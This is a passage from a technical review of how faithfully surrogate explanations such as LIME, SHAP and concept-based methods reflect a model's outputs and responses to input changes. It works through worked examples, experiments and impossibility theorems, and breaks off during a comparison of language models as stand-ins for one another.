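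A loss of, say, 0.05 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Burger therefore defines Target-Model Skill, where $r$ is a reference predictor that the tester chooses:

$$\text{TMS}_\mu(g;r) = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}$$

A skill of 1 means exact agreement with f, 0 means that g does no better than the reference, and a negative value means that it does worse. Here is an example with four inputs and a reference that always returns 0.5:

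| Input | f | g | Squared error of g | Squared error of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.0075 | 0.125 |

The skill of g is $1 - 0.0075/0.125 = 0.94$. This is also its $R^2$, because 0.5 happens to be the average output of f.

A constant is easy to outperform, though. If the reference is instead a one-line rule that returns 0.85 for the first two inputs and 0.15 for the others, its average squared error is 0.0025, and the skill of the same g falls to −2. A reported skill means little unless the reference is something a user might seriously consider instead of g.

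### What LIME minimises

LIME makes output fidelity part of how it builds g. Ribeiro and colleagues define the loss in its objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words or image patches remain in it. $D$ is a distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight $\pi_x$ falls as the copies become less like $x$. The objective's other term, the complexity penalty $\Omega(g)$, is zero if $g$ gives nonzero weight to at most $K$ words or patches and infinite otherwise, so $K$ is a hard limit. Finding the best $K$ words or patches exactly would take too long, so LIME first picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least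 squares.

The loss is therefore squared disagreement over an evaluation distribution made of LIME's own altered inputs, weighted by closeness to the original input. The width $\sigma$ determines how local that distribution is. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) argues that LIME's default of $\frac{3}{4}\sqrt{n}$, for an input with $n$ features, is too wide to count as local. With 13 features the width is about 2.7, and by the formula above an altered input at distance 3 still has 29% of the maximum weight.

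Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model f is highly non-linear even close to $x$, there may be no short linear model that fits it. They suggest estimating the fit on the altered inputs and showing users the estimate. But LIME has already fitted the surrogate g to those inputs, so freshly drawn ones would give a fairer estimate. Comparisons between methods can be unfair for the same reason. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) acknowledges that it scores its own surrogate on the cases used to fit it, and the rival surrogates on new cases.

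### Which inputs to test

A surrogate's agreement score depends on how hard the test inputs are. *AtomEx* (2026) builds scorecards that imitate an image classifier's decision on whether a picture belongs to a class such as "beagle". The scorecards agreed with the classifier 99% of the time when most of the pictures from outside the class showed unrelated things. Agreement was 96.1% for one class and 92.8% for another when those pictures came only from closely related classes. A user who wants to know how the classifier tells a beagle from a similar dog needs a test on closely related classes.

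Agreement can also fall in one part of the population. *Faithful to What?* fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts Californian house prices, after training on districts in the middle 80% of incomes. $R^2$ was about 0.65 on ordinary test cases and on high-income districts, but 0.289 on low-income ones. The paper attributes this drop to the network being much less linear there. $R^2$ alone can't confirm this, since it would also fall if the network's predictions merely varied less among low-income districts.

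The arithmetic of averages explains how a good overall score can coexist with a bad fit at the input that g is supposed to explain. If a tester divides the evaluation distribution into separate regions $A_1, \dots, A_K$, the overall loss is

$$D_\mu(g,f)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu(A_k)\,D_{\mu(\cdot\mid A_k)}(g,f)$$

where $\mu(A_k)$ is the share of test inputs in region $k$ and the other factor is the average squared disagreement inside it. A region with few test inputs barely affects the total, even if the user cares about that region most.

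To measure the effect, Burger generated 2,000 points with two features, arranged in two interlocking crescents, and trained a small neural network to tell the crescents apart. Burger then picked 50 places where the network's output probability was nearly even, between 0.49 and 0.51, and drew points around each from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Burger fitted a logistic regression, the surrogate, to 3,000 of these points and tested it on another 4,500. The skill score compared the surrogate with a constant, the network's average output on the fitting points.

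| Distance from the explained input | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Disagreement in the inner region, close to the explained inputs, was 0.1094, twice the overall loss of 0.0536. This region contributes only $0.043 \times 0.1094 \approx 0.0047$ to the overall loss, so a surrogate that was perfect there would have reduced it by only 9%. At the explained inputs, the surrogate's probability was wrong by 0.19 on average, enough to turn the network's 0.50 into 0.31 or 0.69. When Burger fitted surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels, the inner disagreement hardly changed (0.1093).

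The design makes a large gap likely because Burger chose inputs on the decision boundary, where the network's output changes fastest, and scattered points so widely that each neighbourhood covered much of the dataset. A surrogate fitted to a smaller neighbourhood would probably do better at its centre. The experiment shows that an average can mislead, but not how often this happens in practice. But the weighting problem gets much worse with more features. The share of the same Gaussian's points that fall within 0.3 of the centre drops from 4.3% with two features to between one and two in a billion with ten.

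A tester who can run f freely can solve this by generating test inputs close to the one that matters. Outsiders often can't. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, imagine an auditor who suspects that a company's explanations of its hiring decisions are made up. The auditor sees a sample of applicants, with the decision and the local explanation each one received, but can't submit invented applicants. An explanation consists of a simple classifier $g_x$ and a region $R_x$ around applicant $x$ where it is supposed to hold. Its local loss is the rate of disagreement in that region:

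$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\left[g_x(x')\neq f(x') \mid x'\in R_x\right]$$

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg estimate the share of applicants whose local loss exceeds a chosen threshold, rather than the average loss, because an average can't distinguish terrible explanations for a few people from mediocre ones for many. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting a similar figure, the fraction of test cases with an acceptable local fit, along with the definition of the neighbourhood.

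To check an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that if the smallest region holds a share $\lambda$ of the population, the number of applicants required grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. They also construct a case in which this number is impractically large, where the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions and f labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either disagrees with f on at least a sixth of the region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 20 features, that is at most one person in 1.2 billion. Real data may require fewer applicants, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of images to have tiny regions too. They conclude that auditors need more access to f than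 decisions and explanations alone.

### Test inputs that could not occur

Methods such as LIME generate inputs near $x$ because real data rarely contain enough of them. Setting features to zero or blurring parts of an image can produce inputs unlike any in $f$'s training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the output of $f$ on such inputs is extrapolation. A surrogate may then fit $f$ closely on these artificial inputs but poorly on real ones.

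Burger distinguishes unusual inputs from impossible ones. Adding noise to each feature independently tends to create unusual inputs when the features are related. In a breast cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of a cell nucleus are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger added noise to each separately, a detector calibrated on real cases flagged 66.4% of the results as anomalous. Noise with the same correlation as the data reduced this to 11.7%. For radius and texture, which are only weakly related, the rate was about 7% with both kinds of noise.

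For impossible inputs, Burger defines the probability leakage of a generator $Q$ as the chance that it produces something outside the set $\mathcal{C}$ of admissible inputs:

$$L(Q;\mathcal{C}) = Q(X\notin\mathcal{C})$$

Burger measured how often generated records break physical constraints, using five numerical columns of the Adult dataset of US census records. The test covered 250 people, with 5,000 generated records for each. Independent Gaussian noise broke constraints in 72.86% of the records, and noise that preserved the correlations broke them in 73.20%. Most of these records contained a negative capital gain or capital loss, although the dataset records both as amounts of zero or more. Most people have zero in both columns, and noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in $1 - \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2} = 75\%$ of cases. Resampling real records from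 each person's 150 nearest neighbours produced no violations.

The 73% figure therefore depends heavily on two columns and shouldn't be read as a general failure rate. On a different set of six columns, which excluded capital gains and losses, LIME's own generator broke physical constraints in only 0.21% of records. It still produced many strange combinations, and the anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of its records, compared with 10.1% of real ones.

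Several methods generate more realistic inputs. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) fills the hidden parts of an image with plausible content instead of grey patches. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model replace words instead of deleting them, and beat standard LIME by 34% to 135% on ROC-AUC, a ranking measure. These methods add another model that someone has to validate. If the language model usually replaced "terrible" with another negative word, for example, f's output would hardly change and "terrible" would look unimportant.

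Burger advises matching the evaluation distribution to the question being studied and stating that question. Realistic inputs suit some questions, but someone testing how f reacts to corrupted or hostile inputs needs unusual ones.

### Different coefficients with the same fidelity

In another experiment, Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the Adult data, using six features including age, occupation and marital status. For each person, Burger fitted LIME's linear surrogate to several versions of the neighbourhood, then tested each fitted surrogate on the same 50 real people nearby. Burger kept real records whole in one version and shuffled some or all of the columns in others, which breaks the relations between features but keeps the values in each column.

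| Fitting data | Squared disagreement | Most important feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole records | 0.00642 | (baseline) |
| Whole records, drawn again | 0.00642 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.00641 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.00658 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.00656 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own generator | 0.01718 | 90.0% |

Shuffling all the columns changed the most important feature for one person in five but barely changed disagreement with the forest. Redrawing the records alone changed the top feature for 8% of people, so some of those changes are due to chance. LIME's generator did worse on both measures, but it differs from the others in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference is responsible.

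Coefficients can change without affecting fidelity because different linear models can give nearly the same outputs on the test inputs. If age and years of work rise together in the data, a surrogate that relies on age will agree with f about as well as one that relies on years of work. Burger adds that when f contains curves or interactions, linear models can each capture a different part of its behaviour. Output fidelity can't distinguish between such surrogates, even though they imply different effects of changing one feature alone.

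### Flexible surrogates and readability

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, survey many attempts to repair LIME's low fidelity and its instability. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, replace LIME's straight line with a spline, which can bend because it joins straight pieces at points called knots. They also draw the altered inputs from a ball around $x$ instead of from the whole feature space. Across five datasets, three kinds of f and six kernel widths, their method's error, measured as the square root of the average squared disagreement, was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's.

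Much of that gain did not require a more complex surrogate. An earlier method called LEMON samples from the same kind of ball but fits a linear model, and its error was 47% below LIME's. The spline cut LEMON's error by a further 32% but did worse for a neural network on breast cancer data at LIME's default width, where its error was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228. The test inputs also came from the ball, which favours the two methods that fitted their surrogates there. Even so, better sampling does not make the explanation harder to read, and *LIME-LLM* similarly identifies the choice of neighbourhood as the main bottleneck for text.

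The spline does require more work from the reader, who has to look at its separate pieces to understand g. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.03 a year up to age 40 and falls by 0.02 a year after that. The spline can represent this with two terms, one for each side of the knot, with coefficients of −0.03 and −0.02. Shrestha and colleagues combine the terms for each feature into one attribution. If they do this by adding them, age gets −0.05, which is not the slope at any age.

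Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, start from an ordinary decision tree, soften its splits and tune it by gradient descent. They report $R^2$ on altered inputs around each case, with a neural network as f. Results on three of their eight datasets show how much the benefit varies:

| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
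| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

On California Housing, an ordinary tree achieves most of the improvement. On Ames Housing, the linear model beats both trees, so a more flexible surrogate doesn't always fit better.

The soft splits also make the tree harder to follow. In an ordinary tree, each split sends an input fully left or fully right, which the method encodes as −1 or +1. The soft version uses $\tanh(\gamma u)$, where $u$ is the distance from the threshold. With $\gamma = 1$, the setting Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use, an input 0.5 above the threshold gets 0.46 instead of 1, and the output blends several leaves. They argue that a reader can still trace a path from root to leaf, but that path no longer accounts for the whole output. Repeated explanations also varied more. On Digits, their average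 similarity was 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the linear surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variety may help to find the most faithful explanation, but a user who sees only one run cannot tell whether it produced that explanation.

Both teams infer readability from the form of the surrogate instead of testing it on readers. *ReasonX* (2026) does measure the size of its surrogate trees. As the trees grew deeper, their fidelity levelled off, while the number of leaves grew exponentially and the rules that users would read became longer.

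### Scoring explanations made of concepts

To score a concept-based explanation, such as "zebra, because of stripes, hooves and grass", researchers add a map from the concepts to f's outputs. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that this map should be as simple as possible, because it represents the calculation a reader would do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If the map is a neural network, the reader sees three concepts and their importances but doesn't know how they lead to "zebra".

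Their measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's score by its stated importance and adds up the results:

$$\hat y_i(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}(x)$$

Here $c_{i,k}(x)$ is how strongly concept $k$ for class $i$ is present in input $x$, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted score for the class. Nothing in the map is trained. SURF then compares all the predicted class scores with f's, both directly and after converting them to probabilities. Kumar and Ahuja call this faithfulness, but it is a form of output fidelity because it compares outputs.

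They checked SURF against two older measures by scoring explanations whose quality they had fixed in advance. The best explanation used the weights of f's own final layer as concepts and importances. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. One of the older measures is the test from Yeh and colleagues, which uses a small trained network to map concept scores back into f. The other, from a method called ICE, does this with a fixed formula. The table gives the share of images on which the surrogate's top class matched f's:

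| Explanation | Trained network | Fixed reconstruction | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| f's own weights | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random concepts and importances | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The meaningless explanation got the trained network's best score. Neither older measure detected the random importances, because neither uses importances. SURF's 97.5% looks almost as bad because label agreement fails again here, but the distance between the two sets of probabilities rose from 0 to 0.862 on a scale from 0 to 1. SURF's advantage lies in the lower two rows, since its perfect score in the top row follows from f's final layer having the same form as SURF's map.

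Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. The best, a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations using few active units), had a probability distance of 0.195. ICE matched f's top class on 98.9% of images but had a distance of 0.628. They conclude that none of the methods is faithful, but they set no threshold, and a distance of 0.195 might be good enough for some purposes.

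A trained map can reproduce f's outputs from meaningless concepts because the concept scores may still carry all the information in the activations. Suppose f computes two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and outputs $3a_1$. Someone invents two concepts, "fur" and "wheels", and scores them as $c_1 = a_1 + a_2$ and $c_2 = a_1 - a_2$. Then $1.5c_1 + 1.5c_2 = 3a_1$, so the concept scores determine the output exactly, even though the concepts' names are arbitrary. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) proves a general version. If the activations occupy an $m$-dimensional linear subspace and f's last layer is linear, $m$ random concepts are enough to recover f's predictions exactly. In the paper's experiments on photographs, random concepts did nearly as well as concepts from standard sources.

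The map in the fur-and-wheels example is linear, so keeping the map simple is not enough protection. SURF would also give that explanation a perfect score if it listed both importances as 1.5, because SURF tests only the importance values, not the concept names. Schmalwasser and colleagues test the names by fixing the map in advance. They used artificial images of shapes with known colours and textures, for which the correct rule from concepts to the 36 classes is obvious. They then compared a trained classifier with that rule. The trained classifier was right on nearly every image. With the fixed rule, accuracy fell to 21% when the concepts came from images of a different kind, and to 4% when an object-detection model had supplied the concept labels. Random guessing would give about 3%.

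This test requires images whose true concepts are known, which real applications seldom have. SURF's limitation is that it applies only to f's final layer. Earlier layers feed into further non-linear steps, so a linear map from an earlier layer's concepts to the output would misrepresent f even if the concepts were exactly right.

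## Predicting the effect of changes to the input

People often consult a surrogate to learn what would happen if an input changed. An applicant might want to know whether a larger deposit would have led to a different decision, or an auditor whether f would rank the same patient lower under another type of insurance. A surrogate can get these counterfactual questions wrong even if its outputs match those of f.

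### Defining causal usefulness

An evaluator has to say which changes matter before measuring anything. Let $t$ be an intervention that turns an input $x$ into an altered input $t(x)$, such as "raise income by 1,000 dollars and leave the rest alone". Its effect on f is $\Delta_t f(x) = f(t(x)) - f(x)$, and the effect that g predicts is $\Delta_t g(x) = g(t(x)) - g(x)$. Suppose the evaluator draws inputs from the evaluation distribution $\mu$, draws interventions from a family with weights $\nu$, and accepts errors up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The causal usefulness of g is then the share of its predictions that fall within the tolerance:

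$$U_{\varepsilon}(g,f)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;t\sim\nu}\Big[\,\big|\Delta_t g(x)-\Delta_t f(x)\big|\le\varepsilon\,\Big]$$

The same surrogate can score well for one family of changes and badly for another. For people refused a loan, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) considers only changes they could make, and scores each feature by the chance that changing it alone would win approval. Some applicants have no available change that would win approval, and others would have to change several features at once. SHAP and LIME can still highlight features for these applicants, who may waste effort trying to change them.

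Causal usefulness and output fidelity are related by a simple inequality:

$$\big|\Delta_t g(x)-\Delta_t f(x)\big|\;\le\;\big|g(t(x))-f(t(x))\big|+\big|g(x)-f(x)\big|$$

A surrogate that closely matches f on both the original and the altered inputs predicts effects well. A surrogate with poor output fidelity can also predict effects well. If its output is always 0.2 too high, it predicts every effect exactly, because the error cancels when one output is subtracted from the other.

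A surrogate g that always predicts "no effect" will score well if most of the tested changes don't affect the output of the model f. Anyone who can run f on an altered input can see the effect directly and doesn't need g for that case. A surrogate is useful for predicting the effects of changes that nobody has tried, or for showing a pattern across thousands of changes.

### The output, the altered output and the world

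Suppose a bank's model, f, refuses a loan to someone with 2,000 dollars in savings. Output fidelity concerns what f returns for this application, while causal usefulness concerns what f would return if the form listed 10,000 dollars and nothing else changed. Running f can't settle whether the applicant would be more likely to repay after actually saving 10,000 dollars. Someone who saves that much may also have taken a second job or moved to a cheaper flat, which would change other entries on the form.

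It is easy to confuse how an AI system would respond to a changed input with how the world would respond to the same change. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, describe a doctor who reads SHAP values as a guide to how a patient would fare if someone acted on the highlighted feature. This reading assumes both that f would respond as the explanation suggests and that the patient's body would respond as f does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

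An attribution can describe f correctly and still mislead readers about the world. For example, if one microphone records a voice plus the hum of a machine, and a second records only the hum, a model can recover the voice by subtracting the second signal from the first. The model relies heavily on the hum, even though the hum has no statistical association with the voice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes SHAP, LIME and several other methods for giving credit to such "suppressor" variables, but that credit is correct if the goal is to learn what the model responds to.

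### Two features that always agree

A surrogate can have perfect output fidelity and no causal usefulness, and two features are enough to show this. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and let $x_1=x_2$ in all the data. For example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be the readings of two thermometers side by side in a greenhouse, where $f$ passes the first reading to the heating system. The surrogate $g(x_1,x_2)=x_2$ agrees with $f$ on every recorded case, so its squared disagreement is 0 and its $R^2$ is 1. But if a fault makes the first thermometer read one degree too high, the output of $f$ rises by one degree, while $g$ predicts no change.

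| Change | Effect on f | Predicted by $g=x_2$ | Predicted by $\frac{1}{2}(x_1+x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone rises by 1 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| $x_2$ alone rises by 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Both rise by 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

More data from working thermometers would not expose the error, because every weighted average $wx_1+(1-w)x_2$ matches f on such data. To tell the candidates apart, an evaluator has to give f two unequal readings, which are unlike anything in the data. A generator that produces only realistic inputs has an advantage in tests of output fidelity, but it cannot distinguish f from g here. Whether this limitation matters depends on the family of interventions. Someone who wants to know how the heating responds to a warm day can safely use g, because both readings rise together.

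SHAP's attributions depend on how it fills in the features it hides. Interventional SHAP draws their values independently of the features it keeps, so it runs f on unequal readings. If the average reading is 20 degrees and both thermometers show 24, it gives $x_1$ an attribution of 4 and $x_2$ an attribution of 0. These values measure what f responds to. Conditional SHAP draws only values consistent with the features it keeps. Learning that $x_2$ is 24 then reveals that $x_1$ is also 24, so whichever feature is added first raises the expected output from 20 to 24 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature an attribution of 2, which measures how much an observer can learn about the output of f from each reading.

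The choice affects which inputs people keep. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) says that practitioners often average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with small averages. With conditional values, both thermometers would get the same average, even though f never uses the second.

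Strong correlation between features has a similar effect to exact duplication, which is rare in real data. If a model could use either of two correlated features, chance may determine which one it learns to use. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 retrainings with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income as the most important feature about half the time and the ratio the other half. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

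They also prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each trained model, stay the same across retrainings and put every pair of features in order. If one trained model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio, a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. They propose averaging SHAP values over many retrained models and reporting ties, but the result describes the training procedure rather than any one model. An auditor examining a deployed f has one fixed set of weights to explain, so can give up stability across retrainings.

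### Deletion and retention tests

An attribution doesn't state what f will do after a particular change, so researchers derive a prediction from it and test that prediction. In a deletion test, they replace the features with the highest attributions with average or neutral values and measure how much f's output changes. In a retention test, they keep those features, replace all the others and measure how much of the output remains. If the attributions are good, deletion should change the output a lot and retention should change it little.

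Deleting features and keeping them can give conflicting results when features overlap. Suppose f labels a film review negative if it contains "awful" or "dreadful", and a review contains both. Deleting either word changes nothing, so each looks unimportant, yet keeping either one preserves the label. Only deleting both reveals what f depends on. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that a complete account of $n$ interacting parts of a network would take $2^n$ runs. The same is true of input features. With 83 features, a complete account would take about $10^{25}$ runs, so every practical test covers a tiny fraction of the possible deletions.

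Like LIME, deletion can produce inputs unlike anything in f's training data. If a classifier stops recognising a dog when a grey patch covers the dog's head, the classifier may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may be reacting to the patch.

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They blanked out the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest in every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Because the new network had seen blanked pixels throughout training, they could attribute a loss of accuracy to missing information. Several popular gradient-based methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

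But the retrained network is a different model from f. If someone deletes $x_1$ from the greenhouse data and retrains, the new model will use $x_2$ and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then rate $x_1$ as unimportant, even though the original f depends only on $x_1$. Retraining measures how much information the deleted features held that the remaining ones lack, which depends mainly on the data.

### A deletion score that did not discriminate

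A deletion test can also run without any technical fault and still give a score that doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited models that predict the severity of chronic malnutrition in Madagascar's regions. The dataset had 83 features, including rainfall, rice production and market prices, but only 253 records. For each of 30 test cases, they replaced the $k$ features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest with their average values. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

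$$F_k(x)=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|}$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the input after the replacement. A score of 1 means that the output didn't move, and 0.62 means that it moved by 38%. The table gives results for XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and for a neural network:

| Model and explanation | 3 removed | 10 removed | 41 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
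| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |

For XGBoost, the score is about 0.62 whether 3 or 82 features are missing, regardless of which method ranked them. Ralinirina and colleagues think this is due to overconfidence, since the model's outputs were almost always close to 0 or 1. In some cases SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero, so there was no ranking to test.

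The flat scores could also mean that both methods found the three features responsible for the whole effect, since removing three features moved the output as far as removing nearly all of them. The audit does not report the effect of deleting three features at random, which would help to settle the question. A score of 0.62 for random features would show that the ranking made no difference, and a score close to 1 would show that both methods had chosen well.

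Ralinirina and colleagues also misread the direction of their own score. By their formula, a low score after deleting the top features means the explanation succeeded. Deleting LIME's top three features changed the neural network's output by only 1.6%, while deleting SHAP's top three changed it by 16.1%, yet they take LIME's result as evidence that its top three features are important. Their overall trust score averages this score with a measure of stability and treats higher as better, and it ranks LIME above SHAP, 0.812 to 0.729.

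### The impossibility theorem for complete and linear attributions

Deletion tests assess one explanation at a time, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves a limit on a whole class of methods. The paper considers a user who sees an attribution for an input $x$ and wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model $f$ near $x$, such as "a small rise in this feature raises the output" and "a small rise leaves the output unchanged".

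The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its values add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output of $f$ over a baseline distribution. It is linear if the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. The proof needs linearity for models that are sums of single-feature functions, where each feature's attribution should depend only on that feature's function. Interventional SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes of $f$ along a path from a baseline input to $x$.

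For any rule that the user might apply to such attributions, if the class of possible models is rich enough,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A rule can use an attribution to decide whether changing the input has a particular effect on a model's output. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of detecting the effect across all models that have it, and its specificity is its lowest chance of reporting no effect across all models that lack it. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to exactly 1.

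A single feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the baseline distribution be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the explained input be $x=0.5$. With one feature, completeness fixes the attribution as $f(0.5)$ minus the average output. Now take three models that all return 0.375 when the input $z$ is more than 0.1 from $x$, and differ only inside that window:

| Output within 0.1 of $x$ | $f(0.5)$ | Average output | Attribution | Effect of moving from 0.5 to 0.55 |
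|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $1+5(z-0.5)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| $1-5(z-0.5)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The attributions are identical, so any rule that uses only the attribution must give the same answer for all three models. If it reports "raises the output" with probability $p$, it is right about the rising model with probability $p$ and about the flat model with probability $1-p$, which sum to 1. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, one feature at a time.

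The proof assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough for a model to behave one way near $x$ and another way elsewhere, a condition that neural networks and deep trees easily meet. It also assumes that the baseline distribution extends beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about, so that outputs far from $x$ can compensate for those close to it. The theorem does not apply to questions about the total difference between $f(x)$ and the baseline average, because a complete attribution gives that difference by definition.

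Later papers sometimes misreport the result. SHAP has both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the result as a proof that the two can't coexist. Bilodeau and colleagues did not prove that attributions are always wrong, either. Sensitivity and specificity are worst cases over all models in the class, and a trained network may be much smoother than the ones in the table. In their experiments, however, common methods also came close to random guessing. As a remedy, they propose running f repeatedly on altered inputs. For example, a user can find out whether a small rise in a feature raises the output by raising the feature slightly and checking the output.

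### Replies to the theorem

The theorem does not apply to methods that drop one of its axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness "overly restrictive" and keeps only linearity, building attributions from very simple models whose explanation is clear. Avoiding the theorem this way is not in itself evidence that a method predicts the effect of a change to the input.

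Arora and colleagues instead train their attribution scores for a specific task. They learn a ranking of a network's components such that keeping the highest-ranked ones preserves the output when the others take values from a different input. Only the order matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and completeness doesn't constrain the scores. They put more weight on Bilodeau and colleagues' call for "a method that directly optimizes the task" than on this argument. However, the scores are specific to the training objective, and a different family of interventions may require retraining.

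Günther and colleagues examine the assumption about rich models. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other data points that the prediction at $x$ alone allows. Interventional SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that $f$ is a decision tree. It becomes informative if the user also knows a limit on the tree's depth.

The proof uses the fact that the SHAP values at $x$ depend on the overall average of $f$ and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with $x$. A tree of unlimited depth can store any outputs for a finite set of other points, in leaves small enough to exclude every point that shares a coordinate with $x$. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so if all of them are used to fit a sample of points, none are left for adjusting its SHAP values. Explaining more inputs doesn't help, since the negative result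 holds for any finite number of explanations.

Günther and colleagues conclude that whoever provides an explanation should also provide information about the complexity or stability of f, the function being explained. Their standard for informativeness is strict in counting only what the user can rule out with certainty, but lenient in that excluding a single pattern is enough. They consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

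They also judge an explanation only by what it reveals about outputs on data that can occur. They prove that when two features are always equal, as in the greenhouse, interventional SHAP is uninformative about a class of step functions, because the functions' outputs on unequal inputs, which never occur, can give it any value. But a user worried about a broken thermometer cares about those unequal inputs.

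### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested how well one language model can stand in for another when a prompt changes. They used eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Most of their analysis uses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text.

They measured each model's preference between two answers by its log-odds, the log probability of one answer minus the log probability of the other. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. The 3,270 prompts gave 27,516 deletions per model. For each pair of models, they computed the squared correlation, $r^2$, between the two models' log-odds and between their deletion effects. The median $r^2$ was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the effects. The gap was wider when they deleted single words, with medians of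 0.719 and 0.168.

Random variation doesn't explain the agreement of 0.451. Shuffling the effects reduced it to 0.175, and repeating the measurements gave a ceiling of at least 0.913.

Part of the gap comes from how the agreement on answers arises, however. Suppose two models both give log-odds of about +3 when the correct answer is yes and −3 when it is no, and each adds its own unrelated noise with a variance of 1. Over an even mixture of questions, their $r^2$ is $(9/10)^2=0.81$, although among questions with the same answer it is zero. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the correct answer held fixed:

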